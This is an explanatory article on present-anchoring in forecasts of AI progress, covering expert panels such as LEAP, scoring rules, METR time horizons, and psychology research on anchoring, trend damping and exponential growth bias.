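# Present-anchoring in forecasts and visions of future AI

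## How people's expectations about future AI are collected

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Forecasts can be present-anchored, meaning that they stay closer to the current state, pace or form of a technology than the available evidence warrants. In 2025 the median expert on a forecasting panel gave AI a 20.4% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On 20 November 2026 a researcher working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof has since passed independent computer checks, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted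 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

That sequence of events does not prove that the experts were anchored, because something with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. The answer to the panel's question also depended on an announcement that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has not yet made. How much we can learn about forecasters from an old forecast depends on who they were, exactly what they were asked, and what they stood to gain by being right.

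Military planners were among the first to want systematic technology forecasts. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) traces the modern discipline to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces, written by a committee of experts. In a committee, one forceful member can sway the rest, and people who want to agree stop raising doubts. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then served the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to address these problems. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately and give their reasons, the organisers send round an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their answers over several rounds. The group's forecast is the median answer. Some researchers object that the push towards consensus suppresses useful dissent, but written reasons and median answers remain common in AI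 forecasting.

### Four sources of expectations

The largest one-off surveys go to people who publish AI research. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked such researchers in 2023 when they expected many milestones to be reached. One was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such surveys typically produce a predicted year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports that the median estimate in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Wording the question differently can move such a date by a decade or more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)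 notes that earlier surveys of this kind paid people, if at all, for taking part rather than for accuracy. A single survey also cannot show how any one person's view changes.

In forecasting tournaments, entrants compete to give the most accurate answers to many questions with fixed deadlines, and the organisers score them as the outcomes become known. The best-known series, on geopolitics, was funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. It introduced the term "superforecaster" for a person with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters and subject specialists together to debate long-range dangers for months. It also included some shorter-range questions, such as when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

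In a standing panel, the same people answer new questions every month. The 20.4% forecast came from one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, which take the median expert 44 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with further prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued written reasons.

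Who accepts an invitation also affects the makeup of the sample. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement for directing resources to where they do most good, made up 14% of the experts invited to LEAP but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

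On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that would pay $1 sells for 30 cents, the price implies a roughly 30% chance of the event, and a trader who believes the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers enter probabilities instead of trading. The site scores their forecasts and combines them into a community forecast, which updates whenever somebody revises. Some community forecasts draw on only a few people. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) shows a combined forecast from 17 people, with a median date of December 2035, about a quarter of the probability before 2030 and another quarter after August 2045. Its wording is also stricter than LEAP's. The AI must be "operating independently" and the proof must be published in a peer-reviewed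 journal, so a proof found through a human-guided search, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, would probably not count.

In futures workshops, officials, specialists or members of the public describe a future with advanced AI, or act out decisions inside one. Nobody scores the participants, because there is no single right answer to check a story about 2040 against. The workshops produce scenarios or lists of recommendations, which are valuable because they prepare people for situations they had not considered. They can also show what people picture when they think of future AI, which a probability cannot. The set-up still affects the results. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) and how much warning they thought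 they had.

### Probabilities, medians and intervals

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0% to 100%, usually by a set date. For a quantity, such as the share of work done with AI, forecasters need to give more than one number. LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) would assist in 2030, and each panellist gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The forecaster thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile, or median. They see a 25% chance that it is below the 25th percentile, a 25% chance that it is above the 75th, and a 50% chance that it is between the two.

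Researchers also summarise a group by taking the median across people. The median expert's central estimate for 2030 was 18% of work hours. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. Those two percentile figures show how unsure a typical expert was. The spread of central estimates shows how much the experts disagreed with each other. A quarter of them had central estimates of 9% or less, and another quarter had estimates of 30% or more. The two ranges happen to be nearly the same here, so they are easy to confuse. Murphy and colleagues calculated that 53% of the total variation on this question came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 47% from differences between them.

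A median can hide wide disagreement among experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance of a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. If present-anchoring affected these forecasts, it may not have affected every expert equally.

### Resolution and scoring

A question resolves when the organisers declare its answer under criteria they fixed in advance. For the Millennium Prize question, LEAP requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute of a solution. If humans found it with the help of AI, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Where no outside data exist, the researchers plan to ask LEAP's panel for its best estimate of the true value on the day the question resolves.

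Criteria like these can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's views about AI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, read the Clay Institute's rules and found that it recognises a solution only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a 2% chance for the end of 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked why other panellists were so much lower for 2030, he suggested that they might have given less weight to a hopeful statement by the head of Google DeepMind, or more weight to the detailed rules. A low forecast can thus reflect doubt about how soon the institute will recognise a solution. The Riemann proof appeared as roughly 17 million lines of code without an explanatory paper, so the two-year wait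 cannot start until a qualifying publication appears. The LEAP question is still open and could resolve as "yes" before the end of 2030.

Once a question has resolved, the organisers can score the forecasts. For probabilities, LEAP uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

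Lower scores are better. Suppose one person forecasts 20% and another 40%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it does not happen, they score 0.04 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A person who believes the chance is 20% and says so has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Claiming 40% to look bold, or 0% to look certain, would worsen the expected score to 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters (Witkowski, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). LEAP applies a similar rule to percentiles. It penalises a 25th percentile more heavily for being too high than for being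 too low, and does the reverse for a 75th.

Scoring AI forecasts has limits. A prize that goes only to the top few can encourage extreme forecasts, since cautious ones rarely win. One resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because luck has a large effect on a single score. And a forecast for 2040 can't be scored until then. Murphy and colleagues try to work around this delay by asking both near-term and long-term questions, to see whether people who do well on the near-term ones hold different views about the long term. Whether skill carries over from short-range to long-range questions is still unsettled.

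### Benchmarks and time horizons

Many of these questions need a measure of AI ability that organisers can look up on a given date, such as a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of original, unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. When LEAP first asked about it in 2025, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert forecast was 75% by the end of 2030, and the median public forecast was 50%. These percentages are test scores, not probabilities, although reports often give both side by side.

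Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks in the benchmark, but not how far that ability extends to ordinary work.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon at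 an 80% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR maintains the best-known series of time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records that LEAP's eighth wave included a question on the near-term course of this series. Time horizons suit questions about growth because they have no ceiling at 100%, but researchers must keep finding longer tasks.

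As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. They also contribute to major results in mathematics, most famously on the Riemann hypothesis. Their reliability still varies by type of task. People who made forecasts in 2016, 2022 or even mid-2025 had seen much less of what AI can do, which matters when interpreting their forecasts.

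### The 1974 anchoring experiment

The word "anchoring" comes from experiments unrelated to technology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune, marked from 0 to 100, in front of subjects. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. Those who started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, while those who started from 65 gave 45%. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a salient value and move away from it, usually too little. The number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so any pull towards it was an error. By contrast,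 LEAP shows its AI forecasters the latest measured value next to many of its questions, and that value is evidence about what comes next.

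## What present-anchoring is and how it can be detected

Present-anchoring means letting the current state, pace or form of a technology pull a forecast closer to the present than the evidence available at the time warrants. The term does not cover forecasts that predict little change because the evidence points to little change, or forecasts that underestimate change for other reasons. It also does not specify a psychological cause. Anchoring and adjustment, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed to explain their wheel-of-fortune results, is one of several possibilities.

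Researchers have no agreed name for present-anchoring. *The "Future Is Now" Heuristic* (Givi and Galak, 2018) named people's habit of overestimating the chance that the future will be like the present, which the same two marketing researchers called a bias in *The 'Future Is Now' Bias* (2019). Economists may call it anchoring bias. Psychologists who ask people to continue a line on a graph use "trend damping" for forecasts of less change than a continued trend would bring. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) uses "temporal conservatism" for AI models that expect scientific advances too late. A related term in happiness research is "projection bias", which means exaggerating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's current ones (Happier Lives Institute, *Affective forecasting*, 2022). These terms overlap but are not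 synonyms. Temporal conservatism describes an error in dates whatever its cause, and trend damping can be good forecasting.

### What can anchor a forecast

The simplest anchor is the current level. A forecaster who knows that AI can do tasks of a certain length today may expect much the same next year. Another anchor is the current pace, as when a forecaster expects progress to continue at its present rate even though the evidence suggests that it is speeding up. People can disagree about the present rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but possibly every four months in 2024. A third anchor is the technology's current form, as when someone asked to imagine the AI of 2040 describes a better chatbot.

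A forecasting question can itself supply an anchor. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a survey in which 421 respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date because it relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The old number probably explains only a small part of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Most of the error arose because revenue grew to about 4.8 times the corrected figure, which few respondents expected.

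### A simple model of adjustment

A short formula separates how far a forecast moved from how far it should have moved:

F = P + k(B − P)

Here P is the present value, B is the best forecast from the evidence then available, F is the forecast the person gave, and k is the degree of adjustment from P toward B. If k is 0, the person forecast no change. If k is 1, they moved all the way to B, and if it is above 1, they moved too far. Present-anchoring produces a k below 1, but other things can too.

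Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, applied the same model to forecasts of economic statistics. They treated each forecast as a weighted average of an unbiased prediction, with weight k, and the statistic's recent values.

For an AI example, take the time horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, which METR put at about 1.5 hours in April 2025. Suppose the evidence supported a doubling every four months, and someone had to forecast the longest time horizon eight months ahead. Eight months allows two doublings, so B is 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6 hours. The person forecasts 3 hours. On an ordinary linear scale they moved 1.5 hours when they should have moved 4.5:

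k = (3 − 1.5) / (6 − 1.5) = 1/3

On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, they moved one doubling when they should have moved two:

k = log(3/1.5) / log(6/1.5) = 1/2

Both calculations are correct, so anyone reporting k has to state the scale. A logarithmic scale usually suits quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Suppose the same person still expects half as many doublings as the evidence supports, and so forecasts 6 hours at 16 months, where B is 24. The logarithmic k is still 1/2, but the linear k has fallen to 1/5, even though the person's view of the growth rate has not changed.

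The hardest part is finding B. In the online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter noted that time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous year. At that pace, B is about 7.3 hours and the logarithmic k is about 0.44. At the longer-run pace of one doubling every seven months, B is 3.3 hours and k is almost 0.9. The forecast of 3 hours could therefore come from someone who moved about halfway, on a log scale, from the current level to 7.3 hours, or from someone who trusted the long-run trend and rounded down.

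The eventual outcome is a poor choice for B because it includes news that no forecaster could have had. In December 2025, eight months after the o3 result, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to the log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives that estimate as 289 minutes, or 4.8 hours, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 21. This was nearer to 6 hours than to 3, but one uncertain measurement cannot establish that 6 was the best forecast in April. METR then changed its set of tasks and raised its estimates to 121 minutes for o3 and 320 for Opus 4.5, so even P was less certain than it looked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that model capabilities have since become harder to measure.

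### Similar biases and other explanations

Status quo bias is a preference for keeping things as they are, whereas present-anchoring concerns what people expect. Advisor.ca, a Canadian site for financial advisers, reports that Givi and Galak distinguished the effect they studied from status quo bias in the same way. An illustrator who hopes image generators will stop improving, yet expects them to improve quickly, may have status quo bias, but her forecast is not anchored. A manager who wants a more reliable coding model, but plans for two years from now using today's error rate, may be anchored without preferring the status quo.

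People with recency bias give too much weight to the latest events compared with older ones. This can produce the same forecasts as present-anchoring, and Givi and Galak attributed their effect to "recency in belief formation" in a 2018 poster. A sudden jump helps to tell the two apart. If the best score on a benchmark stays at 20% for two years and then reaches 40% within a month, someone with recency bias may expect more such jumps and so predict too much change. Someone anchored on the current level will forecast a score too close to 40%.

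The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. For example, an AI company's engineers might predict that they will release a model in June and then release it in October. Their forecast was too early, whereas present-anchoring would make a forecast of technological progress too late. Today's date can also be an anchor, with an effect similar to that of the planning fallacy. *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments* reports experiments in which people who estimated how many days remained until an uncertain event gave shorter intervals than people who named a date, probably because the first group counted forward from today and stopped too soon. Anchoring on today's date can therefore make forecasts of AI milestones earlier, even while anchoring on today's capabilities makes them later.

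A forecaster may also stay near the present because of a cautious prior, which is a belief, held before looking at the particular case, that fast trends tend to slow down. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, explain that this can be sensible because, when the data give only an uncertain estimate of a trend, averaging it with the trend typical of similar series reduces the expected error. If someone in April 2025 gave equal weight to doubling times of four and seven months, averaging the number of doublings would give a forecast of about 4.5 hours. This forecaster has used all the evidence, so their true k is 1, but a critic who was sure of the four-month pace would calculate a k of 0.79 and suspect anchoring. Showing the forecaster a longer, cleaner series that confirms the fast pace could help distinguish caution from anchoring. A cautious forecaster should then move most of the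 way to 6 hours, while an anchored one would still fall short.

Ignorance can look like anchoring in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a check which found that Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models of AI timelines had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The check used data from 2020 to 2025, which earlier forecasters did not have. One could test for ignorance by giving a forecaster only the missing facts and asking again. If the new forecast equals the new B, the forecaster had only lacked information.

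### The argument that forecasters were anchored

The usual case for present-anchoring in AI forecasts has three premises and a conclusion, though people who make it often leave some of them unstated:

1. Forecasts fell short of what happened.
2. The evidence available at the time supported higher forecasts.
3. When the evidence stays fixed, forecasts move with the present value.
4. Therefore, the present anchored the forecasters.

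Premise 1 gets most of the attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, states that AI capabilities have "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and describes a persistent pattern of underestimation. But even good forecasters will seem to have forecast too low if we look mainly at the events that surprised people.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a larger, random part. An ideal forecaster predicted the knowable part exactly. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the ideal forecast every time, which is a large error when outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But when only the outcomes above 1.64 were counted, roughly the highest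 5%, the extremist looked better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the ideal forecaster's 1.35.

The simulation also shows why the outcome is a poor substitute for B. Two-thirds of the variance in the outcomes came from the random part, so among cases with a given outcome, the ideal forecasts average only a third of that outcome. Where the outcome was 3, for instance, the ideal forecasts averaged 1. If P is 0, the long-run average, and the outcome is used in place of B, the formula gives k = 1/3. A forecaster who used the evidence perfectly therefore appears to have made only a third of the necessary adjustment.

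People discussing AI tend to select their cases in this way, because an unexpected gold medal in mathematics gets more attention than a benchmark score that rose about as much as forecasters expected. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what forecasters said rather than by what happened. For example, we could take every event that a panel gave about a 20% chance, including the ones that never happened, and check whether about a fifth of them did. Forecasts grouped this way are still hard to judge, because errors about AI are not independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. One development like that can make dozens of earlier forecasts too low at once, so those misses are closer to a single piece of evidence.

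To support premise 2, we have to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known from the data available at the time. Even then, premises 1 and 2 show only that forecasters made too little use of the evidence. Campbell and Sharpe warn that this need not be irrational, since forecasters may have professional reasons to stay close to a common view. Premise 3 helps to separate anchoring from those reasons, and supporting it requires an experiment. Many of the relevant experiments concern weather, games or lines on a graph, so applying their results to AI researchers assumes that specialists react to the present in much the same way when they forecast their own field.

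### Four tests

Researchers can test for present-anchoring by randomising what they tell people about the present, comparing people's forecasts with mechanical ones, checking the direction of errors on rising and falling quantities, or looking for forecasts that are repeatedly revised in the same direction.

Randomising the starting value is the most direct test of premise 3, and it doesn't require knowing B. If two groups have the same evidence but see different starting values, B is the same for both, so the gap between their forecasts should be (1 − k) times the gap between their starting values. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, starting numbers 55 points apart led to median estimates 20 points apart, so 1 − k was about 0.36 and k was about 0.64. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a group who answered without seeing an anchor. They set the anchors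 at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which let them compare the strength of anchoring across very different questions.

Present-anchoring is hard to detect in AI forecasts because the latest value is itself evidence. If researchers tell one group that the time horizon is 1.5 hours and another that it is 3 hours, the two groups ought to give different forecasts. Givi and Galak avoided this problem by telling participants the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, which made the present irrelevant. For AI, researchers could show everyone the same complete series and vary only which point the question highlights.

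Something like this happened by accident in the survey that Epoch AI analysed. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the reference score for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, from 55% to about 72%. Some respondents with lower forecasts had reasoned from the old score. But respondents chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may have differed in other ways. The median forecast was also too high, at 88% compared with a final score of 80.9%.

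Researchers can test for present-anchoring in existing records by comparing people's forecasts with mechanical ones. A no-change forecast gives P, and trend extrapolation gives a rough B, provided that researchers choose the period for measuring the trend before they see the results. If people's forecasts usually fall between the two, and the trend is usually more accurate, people probably adjusted too little. Campbell and Sharpe used a related test that needs no estimate of B. They checked whether the forecast error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, rises with the distance between the forecast and the recent average. In the model, the expected error is (1 − k)/k times that distance. If k is 1/2, a forecast one point above the recent average will, on average, be one point too low. They found this kind of pull toward the recent average in professional forecasts of a range of US economic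 statistics up to 2006.

The direction of errors can separate present-anchoring from a general tendency to guess low. An anchored forecaster will be too low on rising quantities and too high on falling ones. The quantities compared must be really different. A model's accuracy and error rate on a benchmark do not qualify, because one falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament do not fit a uniform pull towards the present. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that entrants underestimated AI progress but expected too large a fall in the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The cost in 2024 was $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Harvey and Reimers found in the laboratory that people predicted too much change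 when a trend was shallow, which is a similar problem for the anchoring explanation.

Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters are absorbing news too slowly. If someone's forecast for the same event rises month after month, anyone, including the forecaster, could have predicted the later rises from the earlier ones. Campbell and Sharpe cite work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found this pattern in forecasts of economic growth and concluded that forecasters "hold on to their prior view too long". A single run of upward revisions may only reflect a run of good news, so the test needs forecasts on many questions. The test also cannot identify the anchor, because a forecaster who revises too slowly may be anchored to their own last forecast rather than to the current state of the technology.

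## Why numerical forecasts stay close to the latest figures

Psychologists have studied forecasting in laboratory experiments, where they control what participants know about the present and can calculate the right answer. These experiments have used weather reports, sales graphs and epidemics. Participants usually forecast too little change when a trend was steep or growth compounded, and often forecast too much when a trend was shallow. Researchers still disagree about why.

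### When the present carries no information

Givi and Galak ran nine studies with more than 3,800 participants, who knew the true probabilities of the possible outcomes. In a weather study described in their 2018 poster, participants saw three possible kinds of weather for tomorrow, with probabilities of 38%, 38% and 24%. Some also learned today's weather. The top two outcomes were tied, so today's weather was no reason to favour either. People who knew it still overestimated the chance that it would continue, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. In another version, the probabilities were 37%, 39% and 24%, and people still leaned towards today's weather when this was irrational.

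Choosing a 37% outcome over a 39% one lowers the chance of being right by only two percentage points. The weather studies therefore show that current conditions can change a close decision when they should be irrelevant, but not that they would outweigh strong evidence of change.

In another study, about a game, some participants learned the current score before the probabilities of winning and losing, while others learned the probabilities first. Only those who learned the score first overestimated the chance that the game's result would match it. This finding fits anchoring better than a belief that leading teams tend to stay ahead whatever the stated odds, which should have produced the same error in both orders. In anchoring, people form a first belief from the present, then fail to revise it fully when they learn the probabilities. The term "anchoring", which Givi and Galak used in 2019,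 also fits the finding better than their earlier term, "recency", because the information that people received first had the greater influence. AI forecasters nearly always know what current systems can do before they see any trend data, so they normally receive information in the order that produced the bias.

In *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found that people give shorter intervals when they count days from now than when they name a date. This suggests a similar process, in which people start from the present and stop counting too soon. The same pattern appeared for distances, which people may judge by counting outwards from where they are. If people stop too soon, the size of the unit should matter, since each step covers more time when they count in months than in days. Warning them about stopping too soon should also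 lengthen their answers. Neither change should make much difference to someone who already has a date in mind and is wrong about it.

### Trends on a graph

Harvey and Reimers compared three explanations for trend damping. The anchoring explanation, under-adjustment, is that people start from the last data point or the average of the series and do not move far enough from it. The context explanation is that people pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen during the experiment. The adaptation explanation is that people have learned from ordinary life how fast things tend to grow and expect steeper trends to slow down.

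Participants looked at a graph of 50 past sales figures and clicked where they expected the next eight to fall. The first experiment, with 662 people in the final analysis, used mostly curved trends. People damped most of the accelerating curves, forecasting less change than the curves would bring. For decelerating curves they forecast more change than the curves would bring, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping.

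The second experiment used straight lines, which make the size of the error easy to see. Of 299 British volunteers, 243 remained after Harvey and Reimers removed those with extreme answers. Each person received about $1, and the most accurate tenth received twice that. One group saw five shallow lines and the other saw five steep ones, with two lines common to both sets. Each line appeared at two levels of random noise, one low and one higher. Here P is the last value on the line, B is a continuation of the line, and k is the forecast slope divided by the true slope.

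| True slope | Set of lines | Forecast slope, low noise | k | Forecast slope, high noise | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Shallow | 0.89 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 2.2 | Shallow | 2.32 | 1.05 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 3.8 | Shallow | 3.34 | 0.88 | 3.15 | 0.83 |
| 3.8 | Steep | 3.68 | 0.97 | 3.90 | 1.03 |
| 4.6 | Steep | 4.15 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.95 |
| 6.2 | Steep | 5.42 | 0.87 | 4.89 | 0.79 |

For the steepest line, people forecast 13% too little change with low noise and 21% too little with high noise. For the shallowest, they forecast about one and a half to two times too much. Adjusting too little from the anchor can explain the forecasts of too little change, and why that error would shrink as the line gets flatter. It cannot explain the forecasts of too much change, because a person who moves too short a distance from the anchor never overshoots.

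Context also affected the forecasts, as people forecast a steeper continuation for the line with slope 3.8 when the other lines were steep than when they were shallow. But context cannot account for all of the damping. The average slope in the steep set was 4.6, so a pull towards the average should not have changed forecasts for the line with slope 4.6. With low noise, people still forecast a slope of only 4.15 for that line.

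To remove the influence of other graphs, Harvey and Reimers gave each of 1,265 people a single graph and analyzed the 965 who remained after exclusions. People still damped straight and accelerating trends, so seeing a mixture of graphs cannot be the only cause. They also showed anti-damping on decelerating curves, which Harvey and Reimers took as evidence for adaptation. But when Harvey and Reimers included every participant, the anti-damping was no longer statistically significant, although the damping of the other two kinds of trend remained.

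The case against under-adjustment is therefore incomplete. The strong anti-damping results come from people who saw many graphs, and context could have produced them. Under-adjustment could have produced the damping among people who saw only one graph. The only result the two together could not easily explain is anti-damping on a single graph, for which the evidence is weakest. However, Harvey and Reimers clearly ruled out under-adjustment as the whole explanation.

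In the single-graph experiment, people also forecast higher values when the figures were labelled as profits than when they were labelled as losses. Harvey and Reimers could not tell whether the cause was optimism or an expectation that managers would act to reverse bad trends. Either could affect forecasts about AI, where people often have strong hopes or fears about the outcome.

### What adaptation would imply

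Growth in nature often follows an S-shaped curve. A population with plenty of food may grow faster and faster, then slow down as food becomes scarce, and level off. The early part of such a curve can look the same as growth that will continue for much longer. A person who has seen many trends level off therefore has a reason to forecast less growth than they would get by extending the current trend.

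Statistical forecasters have found that damping a trend, or gradually weakening it, often works. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison on 1,001 real series in which damped forecasts were more accurate at longer horizons than forecasts that continued the trend in a straight line. A later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed the result. Damping also helped more when the data were noisy, which is when people damp more. On this evidence, someone who forecasts that AI progress will slow may be applying a rule that works well for most series, though it will produce errors on a series that is unusually slow to level off.

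Adaptation also implies that experience should change how much people damp. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who showed people in Canada and Israel four years of exponentially rising food prices. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis were much closer. Keren attributed this to their experience of higher inflation. If he was right, people who have followed AI benchmarks for years should damp less than people mostly used to slower series, such as national income. But exposure to inflation was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

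Adaptation and anchoring may also overlap. Harvey and Reimers suggest that a cautious forecaster's expectation about how trends usually behave could itself be the anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts based on the data. If so, an anchored forecast is not necessarily a mistake.

### The dispute over insufficient adjustment

Most of the graphs in these experiments were artificial. In *The anchor and adjustment heuristic in time-series forecasting* (1995), Lawrence and O'Connor used real series to test whether people anchor on the last value and move too little from it. They found that people often moved too far. One possible reason is that the best forecast for many real series is close to the last value, so even modest random variation in people's judgement will carry them past the best forecast.

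Researchers have also proposed different anchors for different tasks. In *Exploring judgemental forecasting*, participants forecast artificial series that fluctuated around a fixed level, and the long-run average worked as the anchor. A standard statistical method that gives more weight to recent values also described these forecasts, so the results could not show that participants were mentally adjusting from an anchor. *Adaptive anchoring model* describes trend damping as insufficient adjustment from the average of recent values. Anchoring models are more convincing when researchers specify the anchor in advance, because researchers who can choose between the last value, a recent average and a long-run average after seeing the forecasts can make a model fit almost anything.

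*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested the process of adjustment directly. It used a formal model in which a person takes a step away from the anchor, checks whether the new value seems plausible, and takes another step if it does not. The distance covered depends on the size of the steps and on how long the person keeps going. Earlier experiments had recorded people moving in one direction by smaller and smaller steps. But one used a price negotiation, where people have other reasons to give way gradually, and another told participants to adjust in only one direction. The paper's four new studies, with 898 participants, found no evidence for this one-way movement.

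The anchoring effect remains despite that result, since people who saw 65 on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel still gave higher estimates than people who saw 10. Seeing 65 might have influenced them in another way, for example by bringing to mind facts that made a number near 65 seem plausible. Similarly, a forecaster who has just read about the errors of today's AI systems could find it easier to think of reasons why progress will be slow, even without counting upwards from the present.

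### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias means underestimating quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to continue exponential series intuitively. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise their results with a model that can be written as follows:

perceived growth factor = α × (true growth factor)^β

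The growth factor is the number by which the quantity multiplies in each period. α reflects a person's general willingness to give large numbers, and β reflects how much of the growth the person takes into account. When α is 1, β equals the logarithmic k. For most of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

A pollution index, for example, might read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, growing by a factor of about 2.72 each year. At that rate, it would reach 22,026 after another five years. A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 behaves as if the yearly factor were only 1.22, and forecasts about 403. With a β of 0.04, the forecast is about 181.

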